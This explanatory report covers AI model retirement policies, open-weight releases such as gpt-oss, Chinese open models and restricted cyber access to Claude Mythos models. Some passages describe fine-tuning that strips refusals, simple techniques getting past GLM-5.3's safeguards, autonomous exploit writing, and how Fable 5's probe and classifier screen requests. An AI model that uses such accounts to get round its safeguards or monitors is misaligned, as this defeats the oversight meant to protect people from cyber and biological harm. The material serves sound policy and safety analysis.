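OpenAI now promises API customers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice, and it advises businesses not to depend on them for critical work. ChatGPT subscribers who used GPT-4o also got about two weeks' notice.

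Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. The last two GPT-4o snapshots got three months instead of six, and OpenAI's schedule lists no reason. A customer that needs six months should ask for them in its contract, but a contract may not protect it from a government order, such as the US export-control order that shut down Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but it also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each one. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. A developer choosing a model therefore knows its minimum lifetime before starting work. The 60 days can still be tight. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, so the time customers have to test a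 replacement includes the year-end holidays. The dates can differ for customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap because they can sit on a disk, but serving a model requires keeping them loaded on expensive chips, even when few people send requests. Anthropic estimates that cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In August 2025, Altman gave a similar reason for limiting GPT-4.5 to the $200-a-month Pro plan, writing that it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run AI models.

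Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company did this because the model was unusually interesting to study and many users loved it, but does not promise the same for other models. OpenAI may let some developers arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so large customers can sometimes pay to keep a model, but ChatGPT subscribers have no comparable option. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* points them to personality settings and, if the change distresses them, to crisis support in ChatGPT.

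### Repeating research on a retired model

Researchers need old models so that others can check their results. Keeman and Keeman published their comparison in March 2026, and within a year nobody will be able to rerun it through the standard API. OpenAI shut down o4-mini in October and will shut down GPT-5-mini on 11 December and the last GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. Other researchers could score the saved answers again, but they could not test GPT-4o in a new conversation to see whether its weakness with the minor also appears with an adult.

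Retiring a model can also take a tool away from researchers. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort 61,846 #keep4o posts by subject, the reasons users gave and what they demanded. That model also shuts down on 14 January. Researchers who later apply the same categories with another model may get different totals, and will find it hard to tell whether the posts or the model caused the difference.

Even a fixed model gives varying answers because its word choice is partly random, so Keeman and Keeman ran every conversation five times. Researchers have often reduced this variation by lowering the temperature setting, which controls the randomness. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and earlier versions already rejected any value but the default for its newer models. Studies of those models will need more repeated runs to separate a real effect from chance.

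Researchers can record exactly which model snapshot they used and save every answer. If others must be able to repeat the experiment, researchers can use an open-weight model and keep a copy. But open-weight models don't help researchers study how ChatGPT responded to users in 2025. For that work, labs could reopen old models to researchers on request, as Anthropic does with Opus 3, and run them only for the length of a study.

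## gpt-oss and other open-weight releases: access that cannot be withdrawn

On 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI cannot withdraw these models. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, on reasoning tests and could run on a single specialised chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one needed only 16 GB, so a good laptop could run it. OpenAI does not offer either model in ChatGPT or through its own API.

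OpenAI released both gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, even for profit. It added a usage policy, but developers struggle to enforce such terms once people have the files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

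OpenAI said it wanted to help small organisations and emerging markets that could not afford proprietary models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, also saw the release as a compromise, because OpenAI could stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology secret.

### How OpenAI tested for the worst case

Developers of open models had usually tested whether the published version refused dangerous requests, but an attacker can change an open model before using it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing such requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker was an expert who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from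 scratch.

OpenAI tested whether the modified gpt-oss would reach "High" capability, the level at which its safety rules call for stronger safeguards. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below High, as did o3, the closed model it used for comparison.

The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran its own tests, found it about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. However, they all beat the average human score of 40% on a set of virology problems.

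Extra training barely helped with hacking. On puzzles from professional-level hacking contests, the modified model scored three percentage points below o3, and no model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably expose the intruder. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or mismanaging time. Since developers try to remove those weaknesses from every new model, the result was unlikely to hold for long.

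The testing organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read a draft as outside reviewers and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. It added training data on correcting laboratory procedures, wrote a new test from procedures that are not online and updated an old virology test.

OpenAI declined a proposal to compare refusals by open and closed models. It replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about how much an open model could help with real malicious tasks that closed models refuse. The reply is fair, but the evidence still doesn't show how much an attacker might gain by using a stronger closed model for most of a project and gpt-oss only for the steps that the closed model refuses.

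### What users gain and the developer gives up

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights, drawn from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. More people can get the model, and they can customise it more deeply and run it on their own machines. The developer can neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use. All five follow from users having their own copy, so a lab cannot offer the first three without accepting the other two.

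Models that are cheap to run, like gpt-oss, improve public access the most, but gpt-oss benefits speakers of some languages more than others because OpenAI trained it mostly on English text. On a general knowledge exam translated by humans into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6% in French and 62.4% in Yoruba. A Nigerian university could try to improve the model's Yoruba without asking OpenAI, if it had the data and chips.

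An open-weight model is almost perfectly predictable for its users. OpenAI has since shut down o4-mini, but anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can still run the same file. Nobody will update that file, however, so the model's knowledge stops at June 2024 and whoever runs it has to find and fix any faults.

Open weights also make it easier to measure capability and evaluate models fairly, because any researcher can test the published file and publish the results without the developer's permission. OpenAI also left the model's written reasoning visible, and did not train that reasoning to look acceptable, so that others could study whether it reveals misbehaviour. However, a benchmark score describes only the published file, and the model may be capable of more after someone modifies it.

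For customers, security largely means privacy. Early partners such as the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake worked with OpenAI on uses that included running gpt-oss on their own premises. A hospital can do the same to keep patient records on site. The developer no longer has to worry about theft of the weights, since it has given them away, but a government can no longer have hostile users cut off.

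Open-weight release undermines misuse avoidance more than it does the other demands. The model's training to refuse is the only safeguard included in the downloaded weights, and Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero while preserving the model's general abilities. OpenAI advised businesses to add their own safeguards, and responsible firms may do so, but criminals will not.

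Open weights make compliance easier for some users but harder for the developer. A bank can keep its data in the country where its regulator wants it, but OpenAI could not carry out an order to recall gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice accounts for this difficulty by emphasising pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on a model.

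### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI defended the release partly on absolute risk, since even the modified model stayed below the High capability threshold. It also relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that posed by tools people can already get.

The argument assumes that a developer should answer only for the harm its release adds, meaning the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. This works for a single decision but can fail for a series of them. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 80 on some hacking test, the best open model scores 60, and every developer considers four extra points a small addition. Five releases can then bring open models to 80 without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend weighing absolute risk as well.

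The argument for release also assumes that attackers already have something about as good, and whether that is true can change within weeks. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the modified version of gpt-oss generally beat. During the testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have looked riskier a little earlier. However, OpenAI had not given its rivals' models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do.

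The argument also assumes that models with similar scores are similarly dangerous. Wallace and colleagues concede that models may differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to run or retrain. Two models can have the same score, but more people can run one that needs a single chip than one that needs eight.

If all these premises hold, refusing to publish gives up the benefits of open weights and prevents almost no harm. But the same reasoning applies to every later developer, so the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest. Once one strong open model exists, a company that withholds a similar model has to explain what harm this prevents. A similar problem arises for hosted models, as when the open-weight Kimi K2.7 reproduced the output at issue in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

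The argument is strongest for a model no better than the ones people can already download, and it does not support publishing one that is far ahead of them. The range of models it can justify publishing therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### How far open models lag in late 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag has since narrowed. Epoch's Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model at hacking now matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. In April 2026 Mahmood, a witness before the House Select Committee on China, estimated a similar lag of about seven months for Chinese frontier AI in general. A lab that keeps its weights private can therefore expect to delay the spread of new hacking skills by roughly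 half a year. By the same estimate, publishing a closed model's weights seven months after its launch would add little to the hacking skills already available in open-weight models.

The model Barry measured is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

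The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, so their comparison needs outside support. It has some on hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These tests differ from OpenAI's simulated networks, but they show that the reassuring hacking results for gpt-oss no longer apply to the best open models.

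Defenders can use the same skills. Z.ai launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can help people secure their systems. Zhang is less confident that open access favours defence, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, rejects the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. It notes that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building attacks five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. This does not really contradict Barry, who measured an index rather than one skill in two models. Whether the true figure is five months or seven, a hospital has little time to repair its systems. The report also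 describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). If Mistral stored each parameter in 4.25 bits, as OpenAI did for most of gpt-oss, the file would take up about 530 GB and need seven 80 GB chips to hold it. Companies and universities can use a download of that size, but most individuals can't.

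Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed Ergo on two coding tests.

### American companies and Chinese models

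The House committees published their *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The chairs, both Republicans, concluded that American firms choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American model offered the same combination. The report describes the concern that American firms may have to choose between these models and US ones that are expensive or proprietary. gpt-oss was meant to fill that gap, but it was 15 months old when the report came out.

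Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and an assistant. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

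Their argument is more about the risk of dependence. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, because Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They also warn that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

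The comparison fits only in part, because Airbnb's existing copy would keep working if Alibaba stopped publishing models. The firm depends on China mainly for the next version. The committees have a stronger point about undisclosed models inside other products, since buyers may not know they are using one. They add that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests fail to detect.

The developers can gain from giving models away even if nobody pays. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that cheap AI in factories and logistics produces real-world data that developers can use to improve their models. The House committees also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, and say that state funds help them bear heavy losses.

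The report's 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open models, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies would always neglect security for a lower upfront cost.

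Chinese industry experts had already called the investigation politically driven in August and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The warning about costs is plausible whatever the newspaper's motives, since the committees themselves say firms have no equally good American substitute. Replacing Chinese models with American open ones would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because users can strip the safeguards from either.

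### Proposals for releasing weights in stages

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed release with tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and standard tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets researchers who want its health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that withholds the weights.

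The tier for verified researchers is the weakest part of the plan because a single leak turns it into a full release. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked about a week after Meta offered them only to approved researchers. A sandbox is safer, but its users lose the permanent access and some of the privacy that make open weights attractive. The authors accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

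Z.ai tried a simpler version by giving GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify delaying open weights on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But by November the weights were public, and the House committees wrote that a few thousand dollars of computing could remove the safeguards. The delay gave partners at most three months to find and repair flaws.

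Any system of tiers also needs an agreed description of the attacker. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. A model might pass a test that assumes a lone amateur but fail one that assumes an expert with a million-dollar budget, as in OpenAI's study. Specifying the attacker in advance would make it harder for a developer to choose one that gives the result it wants.

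Safeguards that survive modification would make more models suitable for release, but they are at an early stage. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability. They call for better ways to prevent harmful retraining and investment in society's defences against the biological and cyber threats that would remain.

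## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given only to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, four months before Z.ai gave trusted partners early access to GLM-5.3, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to everyone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to organisations that would use the model to secure important software.

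Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

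### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for security flaws in software. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a flaw and let it work alone. They started many copies on different files, beginning with those most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found dozens of flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

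Mythos Preview had a larger lead in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so an exploit that worked there would not necessarily get an attacker into a user's computer.

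In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, compared with at most about 275 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for hacking. Every leading lab was pursuing the same improvements. Users did not need much expertise to get results. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

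### Why defenders went first

Anthropic's argument begins with dual use, meaning that a model that can help a company find flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them.

Fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. Even after writing and testing a patch, a defender has to get people to install it. Meanwhile, the published patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn some already patched Linux flaws into working exploits in under a day, for less than $2,000 each.

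Anthropic also predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore only delay the danger, and the delay would help only if defenders fixed flaws in the meantime.

The head start turned out to be short, since GLM-5.3 caught up at building attacks in about five months.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, though people once feared they would help attackers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer finds crashes but does not write attacks that exploit them.

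### Flaws found, reported and repaired

Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But the update doesn't include the total number of flaws that partners had repaired, so outsiders can't tell how much safer their software had become.

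Anthropic publishes more about the open-source projects it scans itself. The table combines its May update with its November dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It also includes figures that *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the Cloud Security Alliance recorded in May.

| Stage | What it means | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model thinks it has found a flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
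| Confirmed | A human reviewer, usually at an outside security firm, judged the flaw real | At least 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported | Anthropic or a security firm told the project's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | The maintainers released a repair | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. Some reported flaws are unconfirmed because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Users may not have installed the repairs for flaws counted as patched.

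Maintainers did not patch flaws as fast as new ones were reported, let alone discovered. Between the two dates, they received 3,491 new reports, about 21 a day, and patched 532 flaws, about three a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some of those reports were recent, and maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. But even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 60% of the reports made by that date would still have been unpatched five months later. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports are wrong.

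Most of the delay came from a shortage of people. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

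Mythos Preview also overstated how serious some flaws were. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that expert reviewers had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and agreed that 62.4% were that serious.

An outside audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found a similar gap. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for the security data company VulnCheck, also found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger.

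Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than repaired ones. The ledger comparison is weaker evidence, because the 91.4% covers only findings that security firms had reviewed, and many reports did not go through that review.

### Who had to wait

Small software projects had to handle much of the extra work but got little of the early access. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. According to Garrity, one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that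 help secure open-source software. The credits can pay for Claude to draft patches, but they can't pay volunteers to review them.

Foreign banks were also at a disadvantage, because American competitors could use the model to test their own defences. In late April, JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as having access, but Bank of America was also testing the model, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

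People familiar with the plans expected European banks to get access within days or weeks. The banks were still waiting in mid-May, when Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks. Banks could learn about the danger from a briefing, but not which flaws their own code contained.

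Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. In July, large British banks still had no date for access, although Anthropic said it had begun to give foreign organisations access to the successor model, Mythos 5, according to a report on Euronext. Some foreign banks have since looked for additional AI suppliers because they fear losing access to American models, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*.

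Independent researchers also had no access to the model. Willison, who thought the danger might justify a huge investment in security, called the restriction "bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners". These researchers could still use public models to find many flaws, but they could not check Anthropic's claims about its best model.

Security firms outside the group had to compete with CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which had the model from the start. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

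### The complaint that labs pick winners

The Axios article argues that two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms used to compete on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also need a lab's approval. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in April, when its researcher Fouad Matin said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

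Anthropic replied that it chose partners by how much harm a successful attack on them could do. For most of the organisations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Security fixes at these organisations also protect customers who never use the model. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually, and suggested that an independent body might take over large security projects.

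This is a good reason to give Microsoft or the Linux Foundation early access. It is a weaker reason to choose one security firm over another, because early access helps the chosen firm win customers as well as protect them. A published selection standard and a way to appeal to an outside body would address the complaint better than Anthropic's assurance that it chose carefully.

### Whether "too dangerous" was marketing

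In April, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and said that fear helps justify keeping AI in the hands of a few companies, according to Index.vn. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

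It is reasonable for Anthropic to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. For now it publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets readers check later that nobody has changed the document. But a hash proves only that Anthropic had the document on a certain date, not that the flaw is real.

The evidence on capability supports Anthropic more than Schneier. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with it as with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, though Mozilla may also have searched harder. Schneier's point has some force, but only for finding flaws, since Carlini and colleagues themselves say that public models could find serious ones almost everywhere they looked. The greater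 danger was in exploiting flaws, where Mythos Preview was much further ahead.

Anthropic could still benefit from the publicity. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from risky models as they consider selling shares. OpenAI also restricted its most permissive security model that April, which makes Altman's charge harder to defend.

### OpenAI's identity checks

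A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a plan to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time. Willison (2026) reported that users could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed.

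People who passed this check got fewer refusals from OpenAI's existing models. Those who went through further vetting could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to accept more security work. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access to its newer model:

- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, which blocked a request to write an exploit for a published flaw.
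- Verified defenders could get the exploit for use in a test environment they controlled.
- Selected defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also prepare an attack on a live system, as professional testers do with the owner's permission.

OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing to help than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. It could admit more people because it was already selling the underlying model to everyone and needed to vet only those who wanted fewer refusals. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview itself because it believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

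The companies also used different admission criteria. Anthropic considered how much damage an attack on the applicant's software could do, while OpenAI considered who the applicant was and whether the work was legitimate. A small hospital would be more likely to get access under OpenAI's criteria. Because identity checks can't reveal intent, OpenAI also monitors use and may limit access for customers who don't let it keep their data. Like Anthropic, OpenAI chose which partners received its most permissive level of access.

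### Access to Mythos models in late 2026

Anthropic's approach has since moved closer to OpenAI's. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels and said that Glasswing members would move to the highest. In August, OpenAI had added two levels, Blue and Red, to its programme, now called Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and a November help page from OpenAI.

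| Level | Who can apply | Intended work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity, description of work, account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Proof of professional testing, staff background checks |
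| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, checking patches | Identity, intended use, risk |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, controlled research | Identity, intended use, risk, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

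All three of Anthropic's levels include the current Mythos models. A freelance researcher can therefore apply for a newer model than the one Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April, though with tighter limits than a professional testing team gets. OpenAI is now stricter with individuals in one respect, because only Daybreak Red reduces refusals on the company's newest main models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for it.

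Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed its Red Team responses. It sets no target for Specialized Access. By default, approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and its clients may not prompt the model themselves.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the original Mythos Preview price. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public with stronger filters. Anthropic now uses vetting to decide which filters apply. It normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Rejected applicants can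 reapply after seven days.

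## Claude Fable 5: a public release with misuse filters

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of similar strength to the public by selling it as two products. Anyone who signed up or paid could use Claude Fable 5, but safety classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the hacking filters, and only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use it. For either one, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, under half of what Mythos Preview cost.

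The filters are separate from the model, so Anthropic could adjust them for each group of customers without training another model. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry filters but keep the hacking ones.

Anthropic said its filters were now strong enough for a general release, though stricter than it would like. Dianne Penn, who leads the company's product management for research, called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Refining the biology filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Forrester also saw a commercial motive, arguing in a note for business customers, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), that a company about to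 sell shares would not hold back its best model indefinitely.

### From a request to an answer or a fallback

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a login page keeps rejecting valid passwords. As the model works on the request, a detector called a probe checks its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, Fable 5 answers. Otherwise the conversation goes to a larger classifier, and their combined results determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the probe screens all traffic, so the classifier reads only what the probe flags.

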